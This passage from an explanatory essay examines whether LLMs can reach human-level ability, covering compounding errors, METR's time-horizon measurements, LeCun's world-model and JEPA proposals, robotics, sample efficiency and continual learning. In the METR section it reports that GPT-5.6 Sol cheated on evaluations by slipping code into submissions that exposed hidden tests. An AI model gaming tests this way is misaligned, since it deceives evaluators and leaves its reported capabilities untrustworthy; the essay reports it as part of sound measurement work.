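With repair, answers can be a hundred times longer, but at a million tokens the chance of success is back to 0.0045%. LeCun is therefore right that for any fixed e above zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly fail. The same is true of people, who also make mistakes they never notice, but they still write operating systems. The argument counts against LLMs in particular only if e can't become small enough for the tasks people do, and the formula doesn't show that it can't.

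The formula also assumes that every error ruins the answer. Most tokens can't, since it rarely matters whether a model writes "big" or "large". A model that writes a chain of thought can detect a mistake and go back, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to do. Software can also check the work in stages, but only where suitable tests exist. If a job has 100 steps and the model gets each right 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds 0.6% of the time without checks. If a test detects every failed step and the model gets two more tries at it, each step succeeds 99.99% of the time and the whole job 98.8%.

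In practice, errors aren't independent, and one mistake can make later ones more likely. In 2025 Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then had them keep a running total as the words came in, a task that takes no planning or knowledge. The models made more mistakes when their earlier text contained mistakes, and using a larger model didn't fix this. Reasoning models largely avoided the problem. Sinha's team also showed that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. If accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, the task that a model completes half the time grows from 69 steps to 693.

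### METR's time horizons

METR's measurements show whether errors have in fact kept models to short tasks. METR assembled software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, now 228 of them, and paid skilled people to do most of them as quickly as they could. For each model, it then fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs for the task and β sets how steeply success falls. The 50% time horizon, h, is the length of task at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures a task's difficulty and not how long the model works. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

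The first four figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. METR has since corrected a fitting mistake that affected its measurements. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the one for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

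| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | Not reliably measurable |

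The horizon grew at least 270-fold in about three years. If models fail at a constant rate per minute of human work, GPT-4's failure rate was 18% per minute and Mythos Preview's was at most 0.07%. At GPT-4's rate, the chance of completing a 16-hour task would be about 10^-83. All these models produce output one token at a time, so the error rate e isn't a fixed property of that method. METR's Thomas Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes.

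The numbers at the top of the table are very rough. Only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Some models also cheat. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes slipped code into its submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and it cheated more often than any other public model METR (2026) had evaluated with the same harness. Depending on how METR counts those runs, the model's time horizon is anywhere from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, and METR does not consider either figure reliable.

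Equal multiples on this scale aren't equal gains in ability, either. Drew Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR's data also show that GPT-5 failed mostly because it couldn't do particular tasks, rather than because of the random slips that LeCun's formula describes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run were a coin toss, all six would agree on only one task in 32, but they agreed on about two-thirds.

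### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied something close to LeCun's formula to METR's data. He replaced tokens with minutes of human work and proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute, so that

P(success) = 2^(−t/h).

The horizon h is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The rule predicts that the horizon for 80% success is 0.32 times the horizon for 50%. METR had measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons at 15 minutes for 80% and 59 minutes for 50%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered the difference from 0.32 to be within the margin of error.

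Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, and that the agents of early 2025 were bad at recovering from mistakes. People did better than a constant failure rate predicts. About half of them succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but more than 20% succeeded.

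Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve from the study of survival times,

P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up his hypothesis in February 2026 because of this result.

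A lower k greatly improves the chance of success on long tasks. At eight times its 50% horizon, an agent would succeed 0.4% of the time if k is 1 and 9% if k is 0.6, while someone with a k of 0.37 would succeed 22% of the time. But a lower k also shortens the tasks an agent can do very reliably. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours could do 14-minute tasks with 99% reliability if k is 1, but only 50-second tasks if k is 0.6. METR's curve fits about as well as Hamilton's, yet it predicts a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that 99% horizons, which matter for much useful work, are deeply uncertain.

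Even the declining failure rate that convinced Ord may only reflect a mix of easier and harder tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. As tasks get longer, its overall success rate falls by 28% over the first hour but by only 9% between five-hour and six-hour tasks, because by then nearly all the successes are on the easier kind. The failure rate seems to decline although it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's and Hamilton's cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during a task.

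Repeated runs of the same task contain more information, and Zhao uses them to find evidence against a declining failure rate for the five leading models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. The analysis also needs several assumptions that the data can't verify. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, so other statisticians should check it before anyone relies on it. Nobody yet knows whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work, but it is much clearer that newer models fail less than older ones.

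### Errors in real work

Companies' own work is messier than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents completed real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If failures compounded at a constant rate, the October figure for the longer tasks would be about 46% squared, or 21%. The actual 35% is clearly better, though a mixture of easy and hard tasks could also explain the difference.

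These rates are far below what METR's horizons suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of tasks AI can handle in real research, and that the gap is growing. METR itself has found that agents do worse on messy tasks. In November 2026 it added tasks that need judgement, including one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

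That is a serious weakness, but compounding errors don't explain it well, because a model can produce a useless plan without making any errors. LeCun's formula is strongest against the text-only reading, in which a model writes its answer straight through and has no special training in checking it. It is much weaker against the tools reading, which includes tests, repeated attempts and reinforcement learning that rewards a model for catching its mistakes. A hybrid system that planned in many steps could also fail through compounding errors, since they multiply in predictions about the physical world as they do in text.

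### How much a child sees

LeCun's argument about data compares what an LLM reads with what a child sees. 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, reports a recent version for the Chinese site DoNews. A typical LLM learns from about 20 trillion tokens at three bytes each:

20 × 10^12 × 3 = 6 × 10^13 bytes, or 60 terabytes.

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second:

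16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10^6 ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes, or 115 terabytes.

LeCun puts a language model's training text at up to 30 trillion tokens, or 90 terabytes. He rounds this to about 100 terabytes, the same rounded figure he gives for the sensory data a child has taken in by the age of four. A person would need thousands of years to read that much text. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

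The arithmetic is reasonable. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) per second. For two eyes, that is close to LeCun's figure. But the conclusion also depends on a learner gaining about as much from a byte of vision as from a byte of text, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

The number of bytes in visual data or text is a poor measure of how much can be learned from it. A child who looks at a blank wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes by LeCun's reckoning, as much as 7,200 books of a megabyte each, and learns almost nothing. Most moments of vision closely resemble the moment before, while text is more condensed because someone has already decided what was worth writing down. LeCun replies that redundancy is useful, because a learner that predicts one part of its input from another can only learn from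 regularities and would learn nothing from perfectly unpredictable data. He is right, but once a child has learned that walls stay where they are, looking at one for more hours adds very little.

People born blind are a stronger counterexample, as they miss all of those 115 terabytes. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight at about the age of one and later held Isaac Newton's former chair of mathematics at Cambridge. People born blind also learn a great deal about sight. In 2019 Marina Bedny and colleagues found that they distinguish verbs such as "glance" and "stare" much as sighted people do, presumably because they have heard how others use them.

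But blind children still touch things, drop them, bump into them and hear what happens. Their success shows that human intelligence doesn't require vast amounts of visual data. Since no child has ever learned from text alone, we can't conclude from their success that a learner can manage without any contact with the world.

LeCun's comparison applies to training on text alone, which leading companies have partly left behind. Many current LLMs also learn from images, and some from video and sound. There is plenty of video to train on, since LeCun himself estimates that people upload 10^14 bytes to YouTube in about 30 minutes. The comparison therefore counts against the text-only reading but barely affects the others, unless LLMs can't make good use of video. LeCun believes they can't, but that is a claim about methods of learning, and the number of bytes has no bearing on it.

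### The octopus and the meaning of words

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a different reason to doubt that text is enough. In their thought experiment, two people are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict replies well enough to cut the cable and take over one side of the conversation.

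The octopus can manage small talk. When its correspondent describes a coconut catapult she has built, it might get away with replying that this is a great idea, because people have said such things about other inventions. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't work out a useful answer. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, and conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning.

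As a claim about meaning, the octopus argument resembles Searle's and sets no limit on performance. But Bender and Koller also use the bear example to predict that a system without experience of things will fail when it has to say something new about them. They put the bear question to GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, and got nonsense. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. They have an advantage over the octopus, which had seen only two people's messages, because their training text contains millions of descriptions of animals, sticks and injuries.

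Defenders of LLMs argue that a model can learn how things are related from enough text about them. For example, people mention neighbouring towns together, say which is north of which, and describe the drive between them. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested whether Meta's Llama 2 models had learned such relations. They recorded the models' internal activity while the models processed place names, then trained a simple linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from it. The probe placed cities it hadn't seen in training roughly where they belong on a world map. A model can therefore learn much of the layout of the world without seeing it, as Li's small transformer learned the state of an Othello board.

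Such internal models can be badly wrong in places. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. One nearly always gave valid directions, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible roads, some crossing over others. When the team closed 1% of the streets, the model's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 67%. In 2025 Vafa and others trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated planets. It predicted their paths very well, but when they trained it further to output the forces on the planets, its outputs didn't follow Newton's law of gravity.

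A patchy map may work as well as an accurate one on cases like those in training. This is true for planets as well as taxi rides, so the problem isn't specific to text. It supports LeCun's suspicion that good predictions can hide a poor grasp of how things work. A person who knew New York only from taxi receipts would probably also draw a strange map, but she could go out and check it.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

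LeCun proposes giving machines world models instead. At Brown University, he explained that a system that can predict the results of actions it imagines taking can use those predictions to plan. He says LLMs can't predict the consequences of actions, so real agents can't be built on them.

LeCun's argument is too strong as it stands. An LLM can tell you what will happen if you push a full glass off a table, and the Othello transformer kept track of how each move changed the board. Agents that write software also work quite well without much foresight, because they can run the code, see what breaks and undo the change. The argument is much more persuasive for robots, which can't undo dropping a glass and need to predict movements of a few millimetres that nobody would describe in words.

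He also thinks that a world model shouldn't generate its predictions in full detail. In a video of a car on a tree-lined road, nobody can predict how every leaf will move, and a network that has to predict every pixel will spend much of its effort on leaves. Text avoids this problem because a model can assign a probability to each token in a limited vocabulary. In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which works as follows:

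1. An encoder E turns what the camera sees now, x, into a list of numbers, E(x), called a representation.
2. A predictor P takes that representation and an action a, and predicts the representation of what comes next.
3. The encoder also processes what actually came next, y.
4. Training reduces the distance between the prediction and the result, ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖.

The encoder can leave out details the predictor can't predict, such as the leaves, without increasing the distance. But if it gives every image the same representation, the distance is always zero and the network has learned nothing. Engineers have several ways to prevent this collapse, such as computing E(y) with a slowly changing copy of the encoder or adding a penalty when the representations of different images become too similar.

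To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, g, and looks for a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ that makes

‖ŝₙ − E(g)‖, where ŝᵢ = P(ŝᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) and ŝ₀ = E(x),

as small as possible. It tries many random sequences, keeps the best, and varies those to get better ones. The robot then carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan, so errors in the later predictions have less time to build up.

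### V-JEPA 2 and generative rivals

Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, is the best-known test of this idea on robots. Mahmoud Assran and colleagues, including LeCun, first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict representations of the hidden parts. They then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms, along with the arms' movements. With no further training, the system controlled arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data. Given pictures of the goal, it picked up an object and put it in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts, depending on the object.

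Meta's V-JEPA 2 took about 16 seconds to plan each action of a robot arm. Planning with Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating model, took about four minutes per action and worked less well, which supports LeCun's view that predicting every pixel is wasteful. But the tasks were very simple, the team had to supply pictures of intermediate goals for the longer ones, and the camera's position affected the results. Meta also published IntPhys 2, a test of telling physically possible videos from impossible ones. People were nearly perfect, while the models tested did little better than guessing.

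Those robot results come from LeCun's former employer. Brown University and Hindustan Times accounts of his 2026 talks describe what his company AMI Labs wants to build, including systems with persistent memory that can reason and plan, but report no test results for its own systems. Investors found the plan promising enough to put $1 billion into AMI, but that isn't evidence that it works.

LeCun says that generative methods, which produce text, images or video in full, "fail for continuous, noisy data" and that researchers should stop using them to build systems that understand the real world. The evidence is mixed. In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on videos of simulated balls moving and colliding. The generators were accurate in situations like those in training but not at unfamiliar speeds and sizes. They seemed to copy the most similar training example, matching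 by colour more than by speed. But Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, generates video of a scene that a user can walk around in for a few minutes, and it usually keeps objects in place when the user looks away and back, which would be hard to do without some model of the scene.

If LeCun is right about generative methods, the tools reading is doubtful for physical tasks, because LLMs are generative and a search engine or code interpreter won't teach them how objects move. The hybrid reading would remain plausible, since a JEPA is also a deep learning system and engineers can join one to an LLM. Assran's team joined V-JEPA 2 to a language model, and the combined system answered questions about videos better than other systems of its size.

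### Robots and self-driving cars

LeCun often points to what machines still can't do in the physical world, and in February 2026 he said that no robot could do what a cat can do. Robots' poor touch and clumsy hands are only part of the problem. In 2024 Stanford researchers had a person steer the arms of Mobile ALOHA, a fairly cheap two-armed robot, to cook shrimp and do laundry. The same hardware can do far more when a person controls it than when current software does.

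Much recent progress in robotics has come from adapting LLMs, which is awkward for LeCun. To build a vision-language-action model, engineers take an LLM trained on text and images and train it further to output a robot's movements. Google DeepMind built one, RT-2, in 2023. It succeeded on 62% of tasks in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for a predecessor without the same training on web data. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed its system π0.5 cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. What an LLM learns from the web evidently helps a robot, even if it isn't enough.

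These robots are still far from reliable. When the company 1X began taking orders for its household robot Neo in October 2025, it planned to have human operators take over by remote control for chores the robot couldn't do. No method has produced a general household robot, which would need to cope with any home and with unfamiliar objects, pets and children. That is a reason to doubt that current systems are at human level across all human tasks, but it isn't evidence against LLMs in particular, since JEPA systems haven't produced such a robot either.

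Self-driving cars have done much better. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. The company reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Waymo operates only in cities it has prepared for, equips its cars with lasers and radar as well as cameras, and has staff who advise the cars in unclear situations. A person can drive a rental car in an unfamiliar country after far less practice than Waymo's system needed. Still, a machine doesn't seem to need a child's understanding of the world to drive more safely than most people in a city its makers have prepared for.

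Waymo's system also falls between the two sides of the argument. The company said in December 2025 that the system includes a component trained with Google's Gemini, which helps interpret rare situations such as a burning vehicle in the road. Separate networks process the sensor data and predict what other road users will do. In February 2026 Waymo added a simulator based on Genie 3 that generates dangerous scenes for training and testing, so it also uses a generative world model of the sort LeCun wants researchers to abandon. If other physical skills develop in the same way, the hybrid reading will be right, though the LLM may be a fairly small part of the system.

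Skill in the physical world also matters more under some definitions of human-level intelligence than others. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended its method to driving and to using a computer's screen and mouse. METR found similar exponential growth across domains but very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. An LLM could meet a standard based on office work even if robots still couldn't climb a bookcase as well as a cat. LeCun wants human-level ability "in everything", not only in language, code and mathematics. He told the audience at Brown that, even for his own approach, the best to hope for within five years is to be convinced that it is on a good path.

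## Learning from few examples, learning on the job and forming new concepts

LeCun objects mainly to what LLMs learn from, while other critics object to how LLMs learn. An LLM needs far more examples than a child does, it normally stops learning before anyone uses it, and some researchers think it can't form a truly new concept. How much these objections matter depends on the cause of the problems. If the cause is how companies currently train LLMs, engineers could fix it and keep using LLMs. If the cause is LLMs themselves, another kind of neural network might do better. If the cause is deep learning in general, even the hybrid reading of the route claim is in doubt.

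### Words heard and words read

Children learn to talk from surprisingly little language. According to *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025), a child hears about 10 million words in the first two to five years of life and roughly 100 million by the age of 12. LeCun's figure for a typical LLM, which 杨 reports, is 20 trillion tokens. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so the ratio of the LLM's words to the 12-year-old's is

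(20 × 10^12 × 0.75) / 10^8 = 150,000.

At a child's rate of listening, it would take 1.8 million years to hear that much.

The ratio exaggerates the LLM's inefficiency, because the LLM also learns dozens of languages, several programming languages and a good deal of law and medicine. A fairer test is to give a model about as many words as a child encounters and see what it learns. Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track (Wilcox et al. (2025) describe the first round). The standard collection includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and a simplified Wikipedia.

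The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is acceptable, as with "The keys to the drawer are missing" and "The keys to the drawer is missing". A model gets the pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. In the first round, the best model came within about 3% of human performance, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). In the third round, two years later, some entries did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, according to Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. So a transformer can learn most of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears.

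The same models learned much less about anything else. On EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge, they mostly scored within a few points of the 50% expected from guessing. They also did worse than people on GLUE, a set of reading and reasoning tasks, even after extra training on each task. The organizers considered giving the tasks in a prompt instead of training the models on each one, but found that the models couldn't reliably do in-context learning, which means picking up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt. They cite a 2022 finding by Catherine Olsson and colleagues that the attention patterns behind this ability appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. That is roughly 20 to 40 times as much language as a 12-year-old has heard, yet a 12-year-old can learn a card game from one explanation.

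Some of the inefficiency comes from the usual training method. GPT-BERT, which won the previous year's challenge, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words using the text on either side. Charpentier and colleagues trained several versions of it on 100 million words, and the best scored 63.0 on the language tasks. An ordinary next-word predictor with GPT-2's design scored 55.4 after training on the same words. Transformers also learned language better when their memory of earlier words faded, as a person's does. More computing power didn't reliably help in the text-only tracks. The gains from these changes are modest compared with the gap between a model and a child, and in 2025 no entry in the 100-million-word text track beat GPT-BERT overall.

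### What evolution could have supplied

Defenders of LLMs often reply that a newborn doesn't start from nothing. Evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, so they compare an LLM's training with evolution and childhood together.

This reply is partly right, but evolution had little room to store knowledge. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 200 gigabytes. So evolution must have contributed mostly some helpful biases and a good way of learning, which the critics say LLMs lack. But something that fits in 750 megabytes may be simple enough for engineers to find.

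Sutskever thinks people learn better than models, even at tasks evolution can't have prepared them for. In a November 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Ojha's *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era* explains Sutskever's argument that evolution may account for people's skill at seeing and walking, but not for how quickly and robustly they learn mathematics, programming or driving. He concludes that people have a better way of learning in general, and that nobody fully understands it.

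TeamDay's *Ilya Sutskever on Why Models Still Can't Generalize Like Humans* gives Sutskever's example of teenagers who learn to drive in 10 hours. The example is weaker than it looks, because a 16-year-old brings to her first lesson about 90,000 waking hours of moving around, judging distances and guessing what other people will do.

An LLM can also learn quickly after its slow training is over. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found, with other models, that nearly all the benefit of such a book came from its translated examples rather than its explanations of grammar. A person would presumably learn more from the explanations than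 these models did.

The models' failures are harder to explain away in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning gives them far more practice problems than any student could attempt. Yet Sutskever described models that fix one bug by introducing another, then bring back the first when told about the second. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his prediction that 100 times more scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform what AI can do. He has a stake in this view because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion and is looking for a better method.

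LLMs aren't the only AI systems that need a lot of practice. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any text, played 29 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for 60 years would play about 219,000. So the inefficiency seems to come from current deep learning methods. It didn't stop AlphaGo Zero from beating everyone, because the system could easily play more games. Inefficient learning is a much bigger handicap where experience is scarce, such as for a new employee who has one boss and three customers to learn from.

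### Why a released model stops learning

When a company releases an LLM, it normally freezes the weights. Millions of people use identical copies, so if the model learned from one person's conversation, the change would affect everybody, might leak what that person wrote, and would make the company's safety tests out of date. Separate weights for each customer would avoid these problems but would cost much more to store and run.

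There is also a technical obstacle. A neural network that trains on something new tends to lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after a network that could add 1 to other digits lost the ability while learning to add 2. Two weights are enough to see how this happens. Take a network whose output is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

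Suppose the network has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1), with both weights equal to 1. It then trains on a second task, which is to output 0 for the input (1, 0). Because x₂ is 0, only w₁ affects the error, so training moves w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 1. The network now gets the new task right but outputs 1 instead of 2 on the old one. Weights of 0 and 2 would have handled both tasks, but the second task's data contains no information about what w₂ should be.

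Mixing old examples with the new ones solves the problem here, and companies do something similar when they train a model further. It's awkward for a system that should learn something every day and has trillions of tokens of old data. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed adding a penalty to the loss instead:

Loss = L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where wᵢ* is the weight's old value, Fᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This protects old skills, but as the skills accumulate, fewer weights are free to change.

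Networks can even lose the ability to learn. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported training networks to distinguish one pair of image categories after another. Accuracy on a new pair fell from about 89% early on to about 77% by the 2,000th pair, no better than a much simpler linear model. Resetting a few little-used units at a time prevented the decline. These were image networks, so LeCun's world models could have the same problem.

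### Notes instead of new weights

A model with frozen weights can still use new information, because the text in its context affects every token it produces. A memory file keeps notes that the software running the model puts back into the context later. Notes work well for facts and instructions, such as a client's preference for prices in euros, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as an editor's sense of which paragraph will bore readers.

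After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form memories of new events, yet he got better from day to day at tracing a star in a mirror. An LLM with a memory file is nearly his opposite, because it can look up what it did yesterday but has gained no practice from doing it.

Context space is also limited. Someone who reads or hears 150 words a minute at work takes in 9,000 an hour. A context of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, would hold roughly two working weeks of that. After that, the harness would have to summarize some of it or leave it out.

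### Sutton's and Patel's arguments

Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that LLMs are the wrong starting point for a machine that learns from experience. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An LLM learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world.
2. Learning from experience requires a goal, because without one no action is better or worse than another.
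3. Predicting the next token isn't such a goal, because the prediction doesn't change anything in the world.
4. So an LLM has no standard by which experience could correct it.

In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he likewise calls learning and having a goal central parts of the mind.

Premise 1 is too strong even for a model trained only on text, since a lot of text describes what happened next. Premise 3 is fair for next-token training, but reinforcement learning does give a model a goal, such as writing code that passes its tests. Sutton's best remaining point is that this learning stops when training stops. If a released model gives a customer bad advice and she complains, the complaint doesn't change the model's weights.

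Patel disagreed with Sutton about whether LLMs could be a foundation for learning from experience. But he gave a sympathetic version of Sutton's case in the episode description, which Podfriend reproduces. In this version, LLMs can't learn on the job however large they get, so engineers will need a new architecture, which won't require a separate training phase.

Patel had made a more practical argument in an essay that June. He had spent over 100 hours trying to get LLMs to help with his podcast, for example by tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated them about 5 out of 10 at such work, but the bigger problem was that he couldn't help them improve. An employee builds up context, looks into her own failures and finds small ways to do better. Patel argued that written instructions can't replace this, just as no beginner would learn to play the saxophone well if each student were sent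 away at her first mistake and the next were given notes, however good the notes became.

This is a strong objection to the claim that current LLMs are at human level, since human-level intelligence includes what people can learn to do. It is a weaker objection to the claim that LLMs could eventually reach that level. Patel himself gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn office work on the job as easily as people do.

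### How far continual learning has come

Researchers have found ways to change a model's weights with much less forgetting. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught new facts to a model with a large built-in table of memory slots, and updated only the slots most specific to those facts. The model's score on an older set of questions fell by 11%. It fell by 89% when they updated all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small number of added weights.

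LLMs learn well from examples in context, and in January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues used this ability to train a model. They gave the model a demonstration, then trained it to produce similar answers without the demonstration. The model forgot less than one trained directly on the demonstrations, and it could learn several skills one after another. Both experiments covered only a limited set of facts or skills, far less than a person learns in a year at work.

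One product already learns from use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in September 2025 that it updates its autocomplete model several times a day based on whether programmers accept the suggestions. A new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers were 28% more likely to accept them. This meets Sutton's demand for a goal and real consequences. But Cursor's model gets more than 400 million requests a day, and it learns what programmers in general want, not how one particular firm works. To learn one person's job, a model would have to learn from a few hundred corrections, so poor sample efficiency is part of this problem too.

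Memory files help, but not reliably. In late 2025 Qizheng Zhang and colleagues had models keep a growing list of lessons from earlier attempts at tasks in simulated apps, and the models performed about 10% better than with other methods. The team also showed that an older method, in which a model rewrites all its notes at once, could make results worse. One model cut its notes from 18,282 tokens to 122, and its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored with no notes.

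Anthropic tried something closer to a real job in 2025, when it had Claude run a small shop in its office and gave it a file for notes. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claude announced it would end the discounts, but was offering them again within days. Claude did much better later that year, with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, but people had made most of those changes.

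So memory files narrow the gap but don't close it, at least in these tests. Companies choose to freeze the weights, and they partly make up for this by training new models every few months, sometimes on records of how people used the old ones. Forgetting is harder to avoid because deep networks store many skills in the same weights.

### Einstein's jump

In a 1952 letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, Einstein drew a diagram of scientific discovery. A line rises from experience to a set of axioms, and the axioms have logical consequences that scientists can check against experience. Einstein thought that no logical path leads from experience up to the axioms, only an intuitive jump. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that current LLMs can't make this jump. Tom Zahavy works at Google DeepMind, and his main example is general relativity:

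1. Generalizing from data (induction) could not have produced the theory. Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost everything, and the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, looked like the pull of an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce.
2. Deduction could not have produced it either, because deduction starts from axioms and the theory needed new ones.
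3. Einstein found the key principle by imagining a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a box accelerating through space, who would see objects fall just as they do on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. Inventing an explanation for a surprising fact in this way is called abduction.
4. LLMs manipulate text and have no physical experience to simulate, so they can't take this step.

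Zahavy accepts that an LLM given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory, and might even catch the mistake about static gravitational fields that delayed Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann by two years. He also thinks an AI could have noticed that Newton's physics conflicts with the constant speed of light. This weakens the first premise, because a researcher can use a contradiction between two good theories to decide where to look, even when the data fit. His remaining claim is that an LLM would notice the problem but not find the right principle to fix it.

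Einstein's physical imagination may not have been the only route to general relativity. Richard Feynman and others later reached the same equations from a theory of a particle that carries gravity, though they knew what they were looking for. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point out that Max Planck's 1900 proposal that energy comes in amounts E = hν required no bodily simulation. They suspect the obstacle is instead that being wrong has no consequences for a model with fixed weights, so it has no pressure to revise its ideas. This resembles Sutton's complaint. It also fits the agents in Kirgis's experiment, which kept to their plans after repeated criticism, but two projects are too few to establish the cause.

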